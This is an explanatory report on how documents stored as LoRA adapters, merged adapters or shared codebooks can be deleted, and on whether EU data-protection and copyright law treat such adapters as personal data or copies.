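If a document has its own adapter, an operator can delete it by erasing one file, provided no copies remain. If an adapter combines several documents, deleting one usually means building a new adapter from the others, so the operator must have kept those documents in some form. People in the EU can often demand that a company erase their personal data, and an adapter made from one named patient's letter almost certainly counts as personal data.

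### Deletion in different designs

When a system stores the psychiatric clinic's letter as an adapter, the base model stays frozen, so deleting the adapter returns the model to its earlier behaviour. The main difficulty is that backups, search indexes, summaries and generated training questions may still contain facts from the letter. Encrypting each adapter with its own key helps with backups, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable.

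Deletion is harder when documents share parameters.

| How the system stores the documents | How the operator deletes one | What the operator must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter each | Erases the adapter | Nothing else |
| Adapters joined side by side | Cuts out the document's rows and columns | A record of which ones belong to it |
| Plain average of the documents' encodings | Subtracts the document's encoding | That encoding, or the document itself |
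| Learned merger of the encodings | Builds the adapter again | The encodings or texts of all the other documents |
| Indices into a shared codebook | Erases the document's indices | Nothing else, unless training also used the document |

### Merged adapters

An assistant that makes one adapter per document could accumulate thousands, and some questions require several documents at once. *Latent Merger* tests ways of putting many documents into one adapter, using the hypernetworks Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE. Both first turn a document into an encoding, which is a smaller set of numbers, and then compute the adapter from it.

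The simplest way to merge documents before computing the adapter is to average their encodings. If z₁ to z_N are the encodings and m is their average, removing document k gives

(N × m − z_k) / (N − 1)

For example, three documents with the encodings 2, 4 and 9 have an average of 5. Removing the third gives (3 × 5 − 9) / 2 = 3, the average of the other two. The operator needs z_k for this calculation, so it should correct the average before erasing the letter and its encoding. Otherwise, the letter's share stays in the merged memory.

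*Latent Merger*'s own method adds a learned correction to the average:

z = m + g × Δ(z₁, …, z_N)

A small network computes Δ from all the encodings together, and g sets its strength. The clinic's letter can therefore affect the correction made for every other document, and subtracting its encoding would not undo this. To delete the letter, the operator has to run the merger again on the remaining encodings, which takes little time. With 20 documents, it takes less than a millisecond for Doc-to-LoRA and about 45 milliseconds for SHINE.

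But the operator must have kept the encodings of all the other documents, or the texts from which to recompute them. An encoding contains everything about a document that its separate adapter would, so a thief who copies the encodings gets as much as if the documents had never been merged. An operator that keeps neither encodings nor texts can honour one patient's deletion request only by erasing the whole adapter, including everyone else's documents. Merging only documents that belong to the same person would limit the loss to that person's documents. The paper acknowledges that merging may make selective removal harder, but did not test removal.

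Joining adapters side by side makes deletion easier, because each document keeps its own rows and columns. But the joined adapters worked badly. The table shows F1 scores on questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Documents in the adapter | Doc-to-LoRA, joined | Doc-to-LoRA, learned merger | SHINE, learned merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 22.9 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
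| 10 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 30.2 |

Joining ten adapters made the model almost useless because their combined corrections became too large. An operator who wants easy deletion should therefore store adapters separately and load only the few relevant to each question.

The falling scores are not good evidence that merging deletes documents by itself. In a further test with 50 documents, SHINE's merged adapter still scored 21.5, compared with 5.0 for the model without an adapter. These scores are also averages, and a patient who asks for deletion needs to know what happened to one particular letter. An adapter that had lost most of its documents might still answer correctly about a few.

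Some other designs have a similar problem. In FedMosaic, hospitals train one adapter on a group of related documents and use a mask to select each document's part. Erasing a mask would leave the shared parameters unchanged.

### Shared codebooks

A codebook is a fixed list of vectors that many documents share. Katraouras and Rafailidis (2026), in *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*, added one to MAC, the system whose designers suggested compression as a privacy measure. With Llama 2 7B, MAC's encoder turns a passage into 24 vectors. For each vector, the new system, MBC, stores only the index of the most similar of 512 codebook vectors.

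The codebook doesn't change after training, so a document stored later adds nothing to it. Erasing that document's indices removes everything it contributed to the memory bank without affecting other documents. Deleting a document is therefore easier with a shared codebook than with a merged adapter.

The indices also contain very little information. Choosing one of 512 vectors takes 9 bits, and the file sizes reported for Llama 2 7B fit 24 indices per passage, or

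24 × 9 = 216 bits

A typical 512-token passage needs about 2,800 bits even after efficient compression, so the indices can't preserve its full wording, but they could still encode a diagnosis or a PIN. Someone with a copy of the encoder could also check whether a suspected document produces the same indices, which would be strong evidence that the system had stored it.

Despite storing so little, MBC with Llama 2 7B gave exactly the right answer to 16.0% of questions about news articles, compared with 14.0% for MAC. But MBC also trained an extra adapter to help the model use its memory, so the improvement may not come from the codebook. An accuracy of 16% is low for an assistant that has to recall a prescription.

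Documents used to train the system are harder to delete. MBC replaces codebook vectors that go unused during training with encodings from the current batch of documents. A codebook vector can therefore start as an exact copy of part of one document's encoding, although further training may change it. The encoder and the extra adapter also learn from the training documents. Katraouras and Rafailidis trained on documents separate from those they later stored, but a company might train on its users' letters to improve its results.

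If the encoder and codebook were trained on a patient's letter, erasing the patient's indices would leave any trace of the letter in both. To remove it with certainty, the company would have to retrain both without the letter. The old indices would then refer to the wrong vectors, so the company would also have to encode every stored document again, which requires all the source texts. It can avoid this by training only on public or artificial documents. Differentially private training would limit what remains of any one letter but would not remove it entirely.

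### What EU law counts as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data in Article 4 as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition covers information in any form, including text and numbers. Information is anonymous, and outside the law, if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use.

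Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The right has exceptions, for example when another law requires the company to keep the data or when the company needs them for a legal claim. If an adapter is personal data, deleting the original letter is not enough to comply with a valid request.

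The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, addressed AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because they can retain information from the training data in their parameters. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

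- Someone could extract that person's data directly from the model.
- Someone could obtain the data by asking the model questions, whether deliberately or by accident.

The assessment must consider everyone who might gain access, including people who shouldn't have it. A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore need less testing than one anybody can download. The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. For example, even if two decoders cannot rebuild documents from DistilledPRAG's adapters, someone might still extract their contents by asking the adapted model questions.

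A document adapter would have great difficulty meeting this standard. The EDPB considers that a model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about the people whose data trained it. One example it gives is a model trained on recordings of someone's voice to imitate that voice. An adapter trained on the clinic's letter so that an assistant can answer questions about the patient is very similar. The EDPB also suggests that developers document the ratio of training data to parameters. A Doc-to-LoRA adapter for Gemma 2 2B has about 2,000 parameters for each token of the clinic's letter, so a developer couldn't cite limited capacity as evidence that the adapter is anonymous.

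The opinion fits adapters from a hypernetwork less exactly, because it covers only models produced by training on personal data, and a hypernetwork converts the letter into an adapter without training on it. This probably makes little practical difference, because the EDPB relies on the GDPR's definition of personal data, under which information can relate to a person even if only software can read it. The file's label may also be enough to make the adapter personal data, since an adapter stored under a patient's name reveals that the clinic has a letter about that person.

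The definition also covers false information. The EDPB notes that a model may produce inaccurate personal data because it infers the data statistically. If a merged adapter caused an assistant to state the wrong diagnosis for the patient, the answer would still be personal data.

### The argument that models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) reached a different conclusion. It argues that language models do not store personal data at all. On this view, people could still demand the correction or deletion of what they type into a chatbot and what it writes about them, but they would have no such rights over the model itself.

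The paper argues that a language model contains only general patterns of language. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. Its parameters record how fragments tend to follow one another across all the training data. The paper contrasts this with a library card number, which is personal data for anyone who can look up its owner, because its function is to point to one person.

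The paper also argues that extraction attacks do not change this conclusion. They require expertise, money and usually access to the training data to confirm that the output is genuine, and some may be illegal in Germany. Under EU case law, a means of identifying someone does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. Denmark's authority takes a similar position to Hamburg's and compares a model to a statistical report.

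*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) disputes this position, arguing that a model that has memorized personal data could itself be personal data. The EDPB's case-by-case test is also hard to reconcile with a rule that no language model stores personal data.

Even if Hamburg is right about large models, its reasoning doesn't fit an adapter made from one letter. The adapter describes a single patient instead of averaging over millions of people, so any statistics it holds are a record of that patient. It is meant to link the patient to facts such as the lithium prescription, which makes it more like the library card than a general language model. Getting those facts out also takes no attack, because the assistant is designed to load the adapter and answer questions from it.

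Hamburg rejects a comparison between models and encrypted files because no key restores the complete training data. The distinction is reasonable for a large model but weaker for adapters like those of Devine and colleagues, which are designed to make a base model reproduce a document. The base model then works rather like an imperfect key.

The two authorities would therefore probably agree that a company storing the letter as an adapter holds personal data, although they disagree about the underlying language model. They might also disagree about a hypernetwork trained on thousands of patients' letters. Hamburg could treat it as another model that contains only general patterns, while the EDPB would want evidence that nobody could obtain any patient's data from it.

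### When only some holders can identify the person

A company may keep its users' adapters with an outside storage provider, labeled with random numbers instead of names. This is pseudonymization, in which the company can still link the data to people using information it keeps separately. Whether the storage provider then holds personal data depends partly on a 2025 case, EDPS v SRB.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymized data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who has them. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the people, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors, pseudonymized some of the comments, and sent them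 to the consulting firm Deloitte. Some of the people affected complained that the agency had not told them about this.

The same data can still be personal data for the organization that collected them. The court held that the SRB's duty to inform people had to be judged from the SRB's point of view when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote them. It also held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so there is no need to examine the opinion's content or effects. The court set aside an earlier judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back to the EU's General Court.

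The case concerned a separate law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that that law's definitions of personal data and pseudonymization are identical to the GDPR's. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A company that wants to rely on the ruling should check the status of that proposal.

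The ruling would help the storage provider only if the adapter did not identify the patient. The clinic's letter contains the patient's name, and an adapter made from it may let a model answer "Who is this letter about?" If the base model is public, the storage provider could download it and ask. Replacing the name on the file with a number would then do little to protect the patient's identity. Removing the name from the letter before encoding it would help more, although the remaining details might still identify the patient.

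The company that runs the assistant gains nothing from the ruling in either case, because it has to know which adapter belongs to which user. The adapter therefore remains personal data for that company. If the patient has a right to erasure, the company must be able to find the adapter and have the storage provider delete it too.

### Memorized text and copyright

Courts have considered more directly whether parameters can contain a text, but in copyright cases. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim by GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine songs that OpenAI's models could reproduce. OpenAI argued that no identifiable part of the model embodied the lyrics, and that the model computes the probability of a particular sequence of words only when it processes a prompt.

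The court rejected this argument. According to the legal site datenrecht.ch, it was enough that the lyrics were present in the model and could be reproduced from it, and the court treated this memorization as copying. The judgment is not final. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* predicts that the appeal will depend on whether memorization counts as copying.

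Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes a July 2026 case about the music generator Suno, in which the same regional court took the same view. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some information but still counts as a copy. Under this reasoning, a company would not have a defense just because its compression is imperfect.

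The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI. According to The Decoder, the court held that a model is not an infringing copy because its weights do not contain or reproduce the copyrighted works. The courts considered different models and laws, so an English court might still find that an adapter trained to reproduce a single document contains a copy of it.

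These rulings do not decide whether an adapter is personal data. The Munich court also dismissed the part of GEMA's claim based on the songwriters' personality rights, which concerned attributing altered lyrics to them. Copyright protects the wording of a text but not its facts, whereas the GDPR protects information about people however it is worded. If an adapter had lost every sentence of the clinic's letter but still let a model name the patient's diagnosis, it would probably not infringe copyright, but it would still contain personal data.
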